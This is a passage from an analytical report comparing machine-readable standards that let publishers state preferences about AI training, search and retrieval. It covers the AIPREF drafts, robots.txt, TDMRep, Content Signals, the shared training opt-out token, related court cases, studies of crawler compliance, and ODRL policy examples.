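Retrieval is the category that matters most to publishers. The blogger Nate Hake called it the central issue in March 2026, according to IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026). IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that participants cited data indicating that crawling for retrieval was replacing search traffic and cutting referrals to small publishers. Participants also complained that answers blending several sources, such as "Frankenstein recipes", damage brands. EDRLab, which develops software and standards for digital reading, wondered why the group spent so much time on search while leaving the more important category aside.

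Search companies and other AI developers objected to a category defined by whether a model received the text as input, because it would cover much of what a search engine does internally. Some participants also feared that the EU would make the preferences binding, though Open Future pointed out that the Code of Practice's commitment on robots.txt covers only training. The developers' technical objection is sound, but leaving retrieval out also suited them commercially. Hake argued in November 2025 that the lack of finer categories favors incumbents that bundle search with AI summaries.

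Civil society groups have a third set of concerns. *AI Preferences Signaling* (Badii et al., 2025) aims to document the effects on end users other than publishers. Speakers at the November 2025 meeting pointed out that most people with disabilities rely on general-purpose commercial tools. If the maker of such a tool honours a broad refusal, it may disable text-to-speech or image descriptions for everyone and unintentionally harm these users.

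Draft 03 addressed this with a list of reasons for ignoring a preference, including accessibility, research, preservation and safety. In April 2026 one participant wanted to keep such a list because libraries and universities avoid legal risk and would find it reassuring. Another objected that the group had no mandate to write exceptions into what looked like a licence. Draft 08 drops the list and lets each recipient decide whether to follow a preference. Any protection for readers therefore has to come from the definitions, which provide some protection by exempting works that the user directly provides. For example, pasting an article into a chatbot and asking for a simpler version falls outside `ai-use`.

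Someone who pastes only a link may not be directly providing the page. Keller and Thomson mark this as an open issue. If a link counts as direct provision, a publisher's refusal covers pages the chatbot finds for itself but not pages the user names, and one participant in April feared that users would get round site controls this way. If a link does not count, a publisher can refuse a blind reader's request for an assistant to describe a web page. Hake put three scenarios to the mailing list on 31 August and, in the subject line of another thread in October, asked why the group was protecting "non-consensual AI 'user' usage".

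### The definitions compared

Other vocabularies already had a term for retrieval. In April, Keller noted that Content Signals and Really Simple Licensing (RSL) both include an "AI input" category designed to be compatible with AIPREF. Two more vocabularies come from the metadata stored inside media files. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) defines statements that creators can add to a file's signed record of origin, and the PLUS Coalition maintains terms for image rights that photographers embed in their pictures.

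| Vocabulary | Training | Search | Retrieval and generated answers | Broader terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Future's nested categories, July 2025 | Any machine-learning model, with generative models as a subset | Search applications that direct users to the source | Input to any trained model in operation | Automated Processing |
| AIPREF draft 07, August 2026 | `train-ai`: changing the learned parameters of a model used to generate content | `search`: selecting works and linking to them, with excerpts but no summaries | None | None |
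| AIPREF draft 08, September 2026 | `train-ai`: as in draft 07, with an express exclusion for models used only for non-generative tasks | `search`: as in draft 07, and it overrides the other two categories | `ai-use`: input to a generative model, unless the user provided the work directly | None |
| Content Signals, 2025 | `ai-train`: training or fine-tuning AI models | `search`: building an index and returning links and short excerpts, without AI summaries | `ai-input`: input to AI models, for example for retrieval or grounding | None |
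| RSL 1.0 | `ai-train`: training or fine-tuning AI models | `search`: an index, links and excerpts | `ai-input`: input to AI models; `ai-index`: indexing for AI systems | `ai-all` for all AI uses, `all` for all automated uses |
| CAWG | Separate entries for generative and other models | None | An entry for inference, meaning input to a trained model | Data mining |
| PLUS | One ban on all AI training, another on generative training only | An exception for search indexing within a general ban | No separate term | Data mining |

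An EU publisher that wants to reserve all text and data mining can do so with RSL, CAWG or PLUS, but AIPREF draft 08 no longer has a term for this. Some uses fall outside its three categories, and the publisher has expressed no preference about those uses.

### Hard cases inside a search engine

Draft 08's definition of a generative model excludes any model that a company uses for ranking or scoring, even one that writes out reasons for its scores. A search company could therefore fine-tune a large language model to rank pages, and `train-ai=n` would not apply as long as the model did nothing else. CAWG and PLUS also cover this case, because each distinguishes generative training from other training. Content Signals and RSL leave it unclear, because both refer to training "AI models" without qualification, and their search terms mention building an index but not training. One reader could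 treat the ranking model as forbidden training and another as a normal part of search.

Draft 08 is less clear when the search engine trains a model that does generate text, for example to rewrite users' queries. If the publisher has written `search=y`, the permission includes this training, as long as the company uses the model and its outputs only for search. If the publisher wrote only `train-ai=n` and left search out, engineers could read the draft in two ways. It states that the search category overrides the others, which would make the preference unknown. But it also makes the permission for internal training depend on an explicit "allow", which would leave the refusal in force.

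Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, so that software can find similar passages quickly. A company computes them by running the text through a trained model, without changing the model's parameters. The July 2025 version of AI Use covered this step, as do CAWG's inference entry and, read literally, `ai-input`. RSL's `ai-index` is the closest fit by name. Draft 08 counts embeddings as `search` if they serve a search engine, but usually doesn't cover them if they serve a chatbot, because the models that compute embeddings usually do not generate content. A company could therefore index every article marked `ai-use=n` and keep the embeddings for years. The refusal would apply only when the company gave an article's text to the chatbot.

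The vocabularies agree most about the summary above a list of links. Draft 08, Content Signals and RSL all exclude it from search and place it under `ai-use` or `ai-input`, and CAWG's inference entry covers it too. In PLUS, owners can refuse it only through the general ban. The line between an excerpt and a summary remains unclear. A search engine could copy four sentences word for word from an article because they answer the user's question. Draft 08 allows excerpts that help users judge whether a result is relevant, but those four sentences can also make it unnecessary to visit the article. A participant made this objection in November 2025, when the definition still required verbatim text.

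The word "verbatim" would have excluded translations from search. In April 2026, 75 per cent of those who voted wanted to delete it, and draft 08 now counts a translated title or excerpt as search. A publisher that writes `ai-use=n, search=y` therefore allows translated snippets, whatever kind of model produces them. Under Content Signals, the same snippet is both a search result and input to an AI model, so a site that allows search but refuses AI input gives conflicting instructions about it. Draft 08 classes translating a whole article as `ai-use` if the system fetched the article, but exempts it if the user pasted the article in.

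### Hard cases inside an AI company

Developers measure their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. These may include an educational publisher's exam questions. Testing a model doesn't change its parameters, so it is not training under any AIPREF draft. The test may also fall outside `ai-use`, the likeliest category in draft 08, because the developer who runs it is arguably the user and provides the questions directly. The Zürich definition of AI Output would not have applied to a test inside the company, because it covered only outputs presented to a system's clients. The wording of `ai-input` covers the test, though all its examples concern answers to users. The test fits most clearly under CAWG's definitions, because a benchmark question is plainly input to a trained model.

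Nearly all of the definitions fail to cover training on another model's output. AIPREF attaches preferences to an "asset", meaning a digital file or stream of data. Text written by a model trained on an article is a new file with no preference attached. Someone could argue that training a second model on that text still "uses" the original article, but the draft doesn't define how far back the word reaches. The search category goes further than the others because it requires the outputs of a model trained under `search=y` to stay within search too, so a company that trained a chatbot on those outputs would exceed the permission. Keller and Thomson also include a disputed passage that would require anyone who distributes a model to pass on the preferences attached to its training material. This would inform people who receive the model, but not those who receive only its text.

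Suppose a chatbot retrieves an article, uses it to answer a question, and stores the exchange. Months later, its developer fine-tunes the model on the stored chats. Participants agreed in April that if retrieval feeds into training, the training preference must also be respected, and draft 08 accordingly gives `train-ai` precedence over `ai-use`. The training preference also applies under Content Signals and RSL, because both name fine-tuning. It applies even to an article that a user pasted in, because the exemption for users covers only `ai-use`. In practice, the developer can apply the rule only if the log still shows where each passage came from and which preference went with it, and pasted text comes with neither piece of information.

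The wording on fine-tuning also has a loophole. Low-rank adaptation, a common fine-tuning method, leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. At the April meeting, participants agreed to remove references to weights and parameters from the training definition, partly to avoid technical loopholes. Draft 06, which Keller and Thomson published that month, instead covered the "production or refinement" of a model, but drafts 07 and 08 returned to modifying "learned parameters". A strict reader could now claim that this wording excludes low-rank adaptation because the original parameters don't change, though the better reading is that the added parameters become part of the model.

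### Technique or outcome

These revisions are based on the argument that a vocabulary should name the results of processing and leave the technique to the developer. The chairs made this argument in IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), and the editors added to it in their slides. The argument has four premises.

1. AI is a technique that serves many purposes. A preference about whether anyone may use AI on an article is like a preference about whether they may use the programming language Python.
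2. Search engines use AI at almost every stage, so a rule against the technique would also keep pages out of results in which most owners want to appear.
3. Owners care about what comes out of the system: a link that brings a reader, a summary that replaces the visit, or a model that can generate competing text.
4. Outsiders can observe results, whereas internal processing is hidden and changes with every redesign.

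The first premise is true of AI in general, but it barely applies to training. The chairs themselves called training a foundation model a distinct purpose and kept a category for it. Draft 08 describes its categories as "concrete, observable outcomes", and that description fits search well. The other two categories depend on whether a model's parameters changed and whether a generative model received the text, and nobody outside the company can observe either.

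The evidence for the second premise is good, although it comes from companies that gain from a wide permission. It shows that search needs some training, but not unlimited training. In April one participant warned that search providers might train broad models under the guise of improving search, and drafts 07 and 08 address this by limiting the resulting models to search. A narrower permission also carries a risk for publishers that depend on search traffic, because they could do little if companies stopped indexing their content. When someone asked in March whether companies would redesign their systems to work around the definitions, another participant thought they would more likely stop indexing content that they couldn't process with their preferred technology.

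Many owners would reject the third premise. Some artists want no AI use of their work at all, regardless of what the public sees, and the harm that news publishers fear from fine-tuning would not be visible in any single answer.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A reader can see that an answer contains a summary, but can't tell which of twenty articles on the same event the system used, or whether it used any. When participants asked in November 2025 what test would show compliance, an editor said operators were meant to check their own systems. Outcome-based definitions may still help an honest engineer decide what a preference requires, but publishers can't use them to check compliance.

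A developer also has to decide whether it may train on an article before anyone knows how people will use the finished model. In April, some participants feared a "bait-and-switch", in which a company trains a model for classification and later uses it to generate text. Participants strongly preferred a definition broad enough to prevent this, so draft 06 covered every model that can generate content. Draft 08 covers only models that someone uses, or makes available, to generate content. A company could train a capable language model on articles marked `train-ai=n`, use it for two years to sort documents, and then release it as a chatbot. The training would have been outside the category when it took place, and the draft leaves unclear whether the release would bring it in.

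## Reservations and preferences: robots.txt, TDMRep and the shared training opt-out

An owner's choice about a use category has no effect until it reaches the software that collects the page. Site operators can already send these choices through ordinary robots.txt rules, TDMRep and Cloudflare's Content Signals. The AIPREF group is drafting another method, and on 30 October 2026 four AI companies backed a shared training opt-out that the group had not yet discussed.

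### Groups and paths in robots.txt

A crawler that follows the robots.txt standard requests a site's robots.txt file before it fetches other pages. Each group in the file starts with one or more `User-Agent` lines that name crawlers, followed by `Allow` and `Disallow` lines that each give a path. The crawler follows the group that names it, and uses the group marked `*` only if no group does. If the `*` group disallows `/archive/` and a GPTBot group disallows only `/video/`, GPTBot may fetch the archive.

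When several rules in a group match an address, the crawler follows the one with the longest path. Suppose a group contains `Disallow: /news/` and `Allow: /news/weather/`. Both match the address `/news/weather/today`, but the second path is longer, so the crawler may fetch the page. The order of the lines makes no difference, and if an `Allow` and a `Disallow` have the same path, the crawler follows the `Allow`. Two programs that follow these steps will reach the same decision, so robots.txt passes the decidability test on the question it covers, which is whether a crawler may fetch a page.

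A robots.txt file can express only whether a named crawler may fetch a path. A site can object to a purpose indirectly, by disallowing crawlers that collect pages for it, but it then needs a rule for every company's crawler and has to keep the list up to date. The file also can't stop a crawler that ignores it. An early IETF draft of the standard states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization".

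### TDMRep: one reservation in several places

Publishers and technologists designed the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) specifically for the EU's opt-out from text and data mining. *TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep)* (Le Meur, 2024) defines two properties. The `tdm-reservation` property is 1 if the rightsholder reserves mining rights and 0 if not, and software must treat any other value as if the property were missing. The optional `tdm-policy` property gives the address of a web page, or a file in the rights language ODRL, that explains how to obtain a licence.

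A publisher can declare the properties in three places on a website:

- in a file called `tdmrep.json`, which covers the whole site and lists paths with their values
- in the HTTP header, the block of technical information that a server sends with each response
- in the metadata of an HTML page

A publisher can also embed TDMRep values in EPUB and PDF files. Mining software has to check the site file before it starts, then the header of each response, then the metadata of the page or document. Each later value overrides the earlier ones, and a missing value changes nothing. A publisher can therefore reserve its whole site and still release one open-access article.

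TDMRep handles overlapping paths differently from robots.txt, and its wording is easy to misread. The specification requires software to use the most specific match, but defines that as the first match in the list. Suppose a publisher's file reserves `/` and then releases `/press-kit/` in the next entry. Under this definition, the press kit remains reserved because the first entry matches it. A programmer used to robots.txt would choose the longer path and treat the press kit as released. The publisher can avoid the disagreement by listing narrow paths first.

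The specification comes from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and is not a W3C standard. This weakens its position under the EU's Code of Practice, which favours adopted standards.

### Content Signals and the AIPREF attachment draft

Cloudflare's Content Signals add a line to a robots.txt group, such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`. If a site omits a signal, it neither grants nor restricts that use. Cloudflare also supplies explanatory text for the file, which declares any restriction to be an express reservation under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. The vocabulary also went to the IETF as a draft, *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), which was due to expire in April 2026.

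AIPREF's own method is similar. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, let a site attach a preference through a `Content-Usage` line in robots.txt, an HTTP header of the same name, or both. An earlier version, IETF's *Content Usage Preferences* (2025), allowed only one preference per group, without a path. The current draft lets each line name a path and applies the longest-match rule. A news site could write:

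```
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /open/ train-ai=y
```

A crawler uses the `Allow` and `Disallow` lines in this file to decide what it may fetch, and the `Content-Usage` lines to find the preference for each page it fetches. Here it may fetch everything outside `/drafts/`, but the site accepts training only on pages under `/open/`. Pages under `/drafts/` have no preference because the draft specification attaches preferences only to paths that a crawler may fetch. Someone who obtains one of those pages another way would find a ban on crawling but no statement about training.

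A change to a robots.txt file does not apply to copies of pages that a crawler has already collected. The preference that applies to each copy is the one in the file when the crawler fetched the page, though crawlers may use a stored copy of the file for up to 24 hours. If a publisher refuses training on Monday, the refusal applies to an article collected on Sunday only after the crawler has read the new file and fetched the article again.

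Progress on the draft has been slow. The working group's document list, IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, shows that the previous version had expired by July 2026. Illyes and Thomson replaced it on 19 August.

### The shared training opt-out

A new kind of line also has a practical disadvantage. Google's robots.txt parser drops lines that it does not recognise, as Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out, so crawler operators have to change their parsers before `Content-Usage` can work. Kevin Kelley, a technical lead for standards at Anthropic, found a way round this. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, keeps the grammar of robots.txt unchanged and puts the name of a use where the name of a crawler would normally go. He calls this name a policy token. His example reads:

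```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Under the longest-match rule, this group opts the whole site out of AI training except the press kit, for which it states a preference in favour of training. A participating crawler looks up its own name to find out whether it may fetch a page, then looks up `__usage_ai-training` to find out whether its operator may train on that page. The `Disallow` in this group therefore does not stop any requests. A crawler that does not recognise the token will treat the group as instructions for another crawler and ignore it.

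The wildcard group never matches the token, even though `*` normally applies to every crawler without a group of its own. This makes sense because site operators wrote their wildcard groups to control fetching. Many shops, for example, have a file that closes only `/cart/` to all crawlers. If the token fell back on that group, the shop would appear to favour training on everything outside `/cart/`. A file without a group for the token expresses no preference about training. Sasson reports Kelley's observation that this was true of every robots.txt file published at the time.

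The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone may submit one. But *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the four companies announced their support on the day the draft appeared.

| Company | Planned start | Effect of refusing training with the token | Retrieval for AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2027; its crawler documentation specifies early 2027 | Same as refusing Google-Extended, unless the file mentions Google-Extended itself | Also refused in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI |
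| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | No training | Continues, unless the page refuses it separately |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" from 30 October 2026 | No "foundational generative AI training" | Outside the token; existing crawler controls still apply |
| Anthropic | Has started to build support, without a date | No training | Outside the token |

Google plans to go further than the draft by treating the token as a refusal of Google-Extended, according to a post by Google's John Mueller quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026). Google-Extended is a single switch for both training future Gemini models and grounding answers in Gemini Apps and on Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers. A newspaper that uses the token to refuse training will therefore also disappear from the sources for Gemini's answers. It can remain a source by expressly allowing Google-Extended,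 but this would also permit training. The switch doesn't affect ordinary search results, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Google began offering a separate opt-out for AI Overviews and AI Mode in June, as *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) reported.

Microsoft lets publishers control AI training and grounding separately. According to *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026), a publisher can refuse training and still let Microsoft's assistant Copilot cite its articles. An intermediate setting permits grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the grounding services it sells to other businesses. Publishers set these preferences page by page, and grounding is allowed by default.

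Some sites already use Microsoft's older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, to limit AI uses. These tags stop working for that purpose on 1 March 2027, but Sasson notes that Microsoft will disregard them across a whole site before then if it detects either of the new preferences there. If so, a publisher that added the shared token for OpenAI could unintentionally let Microsoft use its pages for grounding again. From 15 December 2026, affected sites can record a temporary grounding preference, which lasts until 30 September 2027.

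OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says that the company's existing crawler controls will continue to apply. It does not specify what happens if a file allows GPTBot but refuses training through the token. The `Allow` could be read as permission to fetch and the token as a limit on use, which fits Kelley's design. Alternatively, the `Allow` could override the token because it is addressed specifically to OpenAI's crawler, as Google will do with Google-Extended. Until OpenAI publishes the details, publishers can avoid the problem only by keeping the two instructions consistent.

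So Kelley's syntax is decidable, but the same three lines will remove a newspaper from Gemini's answers and leave it in Copilot's.

### Nine statements and ten demands

The vocabulary that accompanies the current attachment draft has two categories, training and search. A site can allow each one, refuse it or leave it unstated, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible statements about a path, such as "search yes, training no" and "search yes, training unstated". Draft 08 has a third category, `ai-use`, which raises the number to 27. Content Signals also have three categories and therefore 27 possible statements. TDMRep has three values, or four if a reservation with a link to a policy counts separately. The training token has three values (for, against and no statement).

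More categories would multiply these numbers, but a statement could still only mark each category as yes, no or unstated. It could not include a price, a deadline or a condition such as "only with a link". The ten demands therefore divide quite sharply into those that a yes or no can express and those that need such terms.

| Demand | robots.txt rules | TDMRep | Content Signals | AIPREF with vocabulary draft 08 | Training token |
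|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No training | Only crawler by crawler | Only together with all other mining | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Search without summaries | Only if different crawlers serve them | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. Credit in answers | No | No | No | No | No |
| 4. Research free, commercial use by licence | No | Through a linked policy | No | No | No |
| 5. Payment | No | Only a link to licensing information | No | No | No |
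| 6. Deletion when a licence ends | No | No | No | No | No |
| 7. No passing on | No | No | No | No | No |
| 8. Agents may read but not act | Only by naming agents and closing paths | No | No | No | No |
| 9. Terms follow copies | No | Only inside EPUB and PDF files | No | No | No |
| 10. Reports and later withdrawal | Withdrawal from future crawls only | Withdrawal from future mining only | Withdrawal for future fetches only | Withdrawal for future fetches only | Withdrawal for future fetches only |

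TDMRep meets the fourth demand slightly better than its one-digit reservation value suggests. In the EU, a plain `tdm-reservation: 1` requires commercial miners to ask permission, while Article 3 still allows mining for scientific research. Elsewhere, the publisher has to make that distinction in the linked policy.

On the ninth demand, Illyes and Thomson acknowledge that preferences embedded in a file would travel with it, and that a registry could keep preferences attached to a work across sites, but they define neither approach. Embedding would need a separate method for each file format, and plain text has no standard place for metadata.

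### The case for a small signal

Supporters of the token argue that companies will adopt a signal only if it is simple. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, says the token's main advantage is that many existing crawlers can read it almost immediately. Site owners would no longer have to maintain a growing list of crawlers to refuse. Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, also thinks the token could become the de facto standard whatever the IETF decides, because the four largest search and AI providers have promised to support it.

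This is a good argument about training, and richer schemes have had much less success in winning such promises. But in most cases there is only a promise so far, and Meta has not made one. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes two further critics. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers working on standards, called joint adoption before the IETF had completed its review "the antithesis" of the standards process. He also objected that the draft, as he reads it, permits training unless a publisher opts out. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive called the token "window dressing" because none of the companies has promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using archives such as Common Crawl. He still considered it worth having as one of many controls.

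The main complaint is that the token leaves out retrieval, the use that now worries publishers most. Cooper finds it notable that the token also omits search, even though its supporters include the companies that control nearly the whole web search market. Those companies could have made it easy for a site to declare "search yes, training no".

These omissions stem from disagreement about definitions and commercial interests, not from a need for simplicity. AIPREF has largely settled what training means but is still arguing about the use of content in answers. Kelley's design assigns one token to each purpose, so a second three-line group for search or retrieval would be just as easy to parse. Microsoft is adding a separate control for grounding at the same time, which suggests that at least one company finds the distinction workable. A training-only signal is a reasonable first step if the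 companies extend it when the argument over answers ends. If they do not, it could reduce the pressure on them to accept anything more.

### What courts require of a reservation

In the EU, a signal's form can determine whether it has legal effect. The Copyright Directive calls for machine-readable means but does not specify how capable the machine has to be. *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression* (Vaughan, 2026) proposes two criteria: software must be able to parse the expression and to interpret it. Software can easily parse a sentence in a website's terms but may be unable to interpret it.

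The main German case concerns such a sentence. In 2021 LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets for training image models, downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke to check whether it matched its description. The picture came from the site of a picture agency whose terms forbade automated programs. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court rejected Kneschke's claim because it considered the copying scientific research, for which no opt-out exists. The court did not have to decide whether a reservation in natural language is machine-readable, but said it could well be, given AI's current ability to process text.

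The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and took a stricter view of the agency's terms. It held that the general exception for text and data mining also covered LAION's copying, because the reservation in those terms was not machine-readable with the technology available in 2021. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

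The Amsterdam District Court also took a strict approach in DPG Media v HowardsHome. HowardsHome ran a news monitoring service that collected articles from publishers' sites. The publishers had named GPTBot and a few other AI crawlers in robots.txt, but the court held that refusing those crawlers was not a reservation against HowardsHome. The judgment shows that a publisher who refuses crawlers by name has to know in advance which ones will come. A signal that names a use avoids this problem, though the training token would not have helped DPG Media, because HowardsHome was not training a generative model.

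The Hamburg appeal court's test resembles Advocate General Szpunar's in the Like Company case. Under either test, the same sentence reserving rights could be invalid against a crawler in 2021 but valid against one in 2026. This makes sense as law, because it would be odd to excuse a company whose own model can read the terms. But it is a poor rule for software, because an engineer cannot tell from the sentence alone whether it is valid. Publishers that want certainty should use a fixed signal and cover every kind of mining they wish to reserve.

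### Whether crawlers comply

Robots.txt works only if crawlers obey it. *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested compliance using web logs from the researchers' own university. The researchers changed the robots.txt file in controlled steps, with directives ranging from a request to slow down to a complete ban, and observed 130 self-identified bots and many anonymous ones over 40 days. Bots complied less often as the directives became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely requested the file at all. The controlled changes make this better evidence than a simple count of visits, although one university's sites may attract an unusual mix of bots.

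*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured how crawlers behave and surveyed 203 professional artists. It found strong demand among the artists for tools like robots.txt, but about 60 per cent of them had never heard of robots.txt itself. Many of those who had could not edit the file because a hosting platform controlled it. In the crawler tests, the large AI companies' training crawlers mostly obeyed robots.txt, with the clear exception of ByteDance's Bytespider. Crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants obeyed it much less reliably.

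The two studies are compatible. A publisher can expect a well-known training crawler to respect a refusal more often than an assistant or an anonymous scraper would, so the signals work best against the companies with the most to lose from being caught. Liu and colleagues also tested network-level blocking and found that it gave stronger protection but had limitations too.

Abu-Fadel reports a more recent count by the analytics firm ScalePost, which tracked more than 50 publisher properties and found that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made roughly a billion requests in 30 days. Of these, 0.15 per cent were for robots.txt. That is roughly 1.5 million requests, or up to about 1,000 per property per day, while a crawler that stores the file for 24 hours needs to request it only once a day. The percentage is low because the crawlers fetch so many other pages, and the average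 does not show whether a particular crawler read the file or obeyed it.

All these methods work because a forbidden fetch leaves an entry in the server logs. `Content-Signal`, `Content-Usage` and the new token govern what happens after the fetch. A crawler requests the same pages whether or not its operator honours the token, so publishers will not be able to tell from their logs which of the four companies keep their promise.

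## Permissions, prohibitions and duties: ODRL

A publisher that wants credit, payment or deletion has to attach conditions to a permission. A yes-or-no signal can't express those conditions, but the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) can. *Towards a Formal Semantics of the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL 2.2)*, by Bonatti, Fornara and Harth, reports that ODRL was designed for digital rights management, the software that restricts copying of music and e-books, and that people now also use it for data licences, privacy policies and access control. ODRL became a W3C standard in 2018, and TDMRep's optional policy file uses it.

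### Rules and their parts

W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) defines a policy as a group of one or more rules. Each rule is a permission, a prohibition or a duty. A rule concerns an action, such as printing, and usually an asset, such as an article or a collection of articles. The people and organisations involved are called parties. The assigner issues the rule, and the assignee receives it.

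A constraint compares two values to limit when a rule applies. In `dateTime lt 2028-01-01`, the left operand is the date of use, the operator means "less than", and the right operand is the limit. The same kind of comparison is a refinement when it narrows an action, for example to printing at no more than 1,200 dots per inch, or selects members of a collection.

A permission with a duty applies only if someone fulfils the duty. A duty can also belong to the policy as a whole, and ODRL then calls it an obligation. A consequence is a further duty for a party that fails to fulfil either. In one of the W3C's examples, a party that fails to delete a document must still delete it and also pay ten euros to a charity. A remedy is a duty for someone who has broken a prohibition. A publisher that prohibits training could require the violator to delete the model as the remedy.

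The core standard defines only two actions, `use` and `transfer` (of ownership). Every other action falls under one of them, and a rule about a broad action also covers the narrower actions under it. W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* (2018) lists more specific terms, including `attribute`, `delete` and `purpose`, in a non-binding Common Vocabulary. A community that wants to use these terms adopts them in a profile, a set of terms with its own identifier, and can define new terms there too.

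### A policy for credit and research

Suppose a newspaper allows AI answers to use an article if they credit the newspaper with a link, which is the third of the ten demands. It also wants to allow research training free of charge and to license commercial training, which is the fourth. It defines a profile whose terms begin with `ai:` and publishes this policy:

```json
{
  "@context": "news-ai.jsonld",
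  "@type": "Offer",
  "uid": "urn:example:policy:1",
  "profile": "urn:example:profile:news-ai",
  "assigner": "urn:example:newspaper",
  "target": "urn:example:article:417",
  "permission": [
    {
      "action": "ai:answer",
      "duty": [{
        "action": "ai:credit-link",
        "attributedParty": "urn:example:newspaper"
      }]
    },
    {
      "action": "ai:train",
      "constraint": [{
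        "leftOperand": "purpose",
        "operator": "eq",
        "rightOperand": { "@id": "ai:research" }
      }]
    },
    {
      "action": "ai:train",
      "constraint": [{
        "leftOperand": "purpose",
        "operator": "eq",
        "rightOperand": { "@id": "ai:commercial" }
      }],
      "duty": [{
        "action": "obtainConsent",
        "consentingParty": "urn:example:newspaper"
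      }]
    }
  ]
}
```

The `@context` line points to a file that translates the short names into full identifiers. The newspaper's file contains the W3C's standard definitions and adds the `ai:` terms. The next line makes the policy an Offer, which announces terms but does not grant them, so a university would still have to accept it before training a model. The information model contains no procedure for accepting an offer.

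The `uid` line identifies the policy, and the `profile` line identifies the extra terms that software has to understand. The assigner is the newspaper and the target is article 417. Both are given at the top of the policy, so they apply to all three permissions.

The first permission allows `ai:answer`, which the profile defines as giving the article's text to a model as input for an answer. The permission carries a duty, `ai:credit-link`. The profile has to define this narrower action because the Common Vocabulary's `attribute` would require credit but not a link.

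The remaining two permissions cover training. One allows training for research and imposes no duty on the developer. The other allows training for commercial use if the developer obtains the newspaper's verifiable consent, and the newspaper can sell a licence at that point. Software can compare the purpose with either term, but the profile still has to define "research" and "commercial".

### The ten demands in ODRL

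With only the core standard, a publisher can forbid every use of an article but cannot single out training. Most of the ten demands therefore need a profile, and ODRL's structure also causes problems for some.

| Demand | Result | Useful existing terms | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No training | Needs a profile | `prohibition` | A word for training |
| 2. Search without summaries | Needs a profile | `index` | A word for generated answers |
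| 3. Credit in answers | Needs a profile, and readers can differ | `attribute` | Words for answers and links; a way to require credit every time |
| 4. Research free, commercial training by licence | Needs a profile | `purpose`, `obtainConsent` | A word for training; definitions of the purposes |
| 5. Payment per crawl or per answer | Needs a profile, and readers can differ | `compensate`, `payAmount`, `unitOfCount` | Units to count; a way to make the payment recur |
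| 6. Deletion when a licence ends | Needs a profile, and readers can differ | `delete` | A deadline counted from the end of the licence |
| 7. No passing on | Needs a profile for files; no settled way for text from a second model | `distribute`, `nextPolicy`, `output` | A link from an article to a model and its output |
| 8. Agents may read but not act | Needs a profile, and readers can differ on bulk copying | `read`, `count` | Words for logging in and buying; a limit on a whole archive |
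| 9. Terms follow copies | Core ODRL expresses it | `uid`, `hasPolicy` | A way to recognise a copy |
| 10. Reports and later withdrawal | Core ODRL can replace a policy; reports need a profile | `isReplacedBy`, `inform` | Reporting dates; the effect of withdrawal on trained models |

ODRL does best on the ninth demand. An asset's identifier does not have to be a web address, so a publisher could use the kind of content fingerprint that STM asks its members to evaluate. The rule would then apply to the work itself, whichever site hosted a copy. But ODRL does not specify how a crawler should match a copy to its identifier.

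The core standard also covers part of the tenth demand. If a policy names its replacement, software must treat the old policy as void and fetch the new one. A publisher can change an offer this way, but the change reaches only companies that read the policy again.

### Missing words

One W3C group has begun to supply the missing AI terms. Its *ODRL AI Vocabulary Profile*, labelled "VERY EARLY DRAFT and NOT COMPLETE", surveys the AIPREF, CAWG, PLUS and RSL vocabularies and concludes that they differ, overlap and do not interoperate. The profile defines `index` and `data-mine`, the latter in words close to the EU directive's. Its example permits `ai-train` for research and development and prohibits `ai-augment`, but the profile does not yet define either term.

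The group is still debating basic questions. According to the minutes in W3C's *Meeting* (2026), members asked in June whether "data mining" was the best top-level concept, since the industry sees it as an older term. They also planned to ask what happens to data after an AI system has processed it.

TDMRep's policy file is a working but very narrow ODRL profile. Le Meur specifies that the file must be an Offer that identifies the rightsholder, and that it should contain no prohibitions or obligations. Its permissions can use only one action, `tdm:mine`, which covers text and data mining. A publisher can require consent before mining, but the profile has no separate action for training.

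W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol*, a proposal from November 2025, would add more detail to this file. It would let the policy distinguish purposes, while leaving the reservation and the link to the policy unchanged. A publisher could, for instance, permit mining for every purpose except `train-ai`, a term borrowed from AIPREF. This is useful for books because a publisher could edit the policy on its website without reissuing the EPUB and PDF files that link to it.

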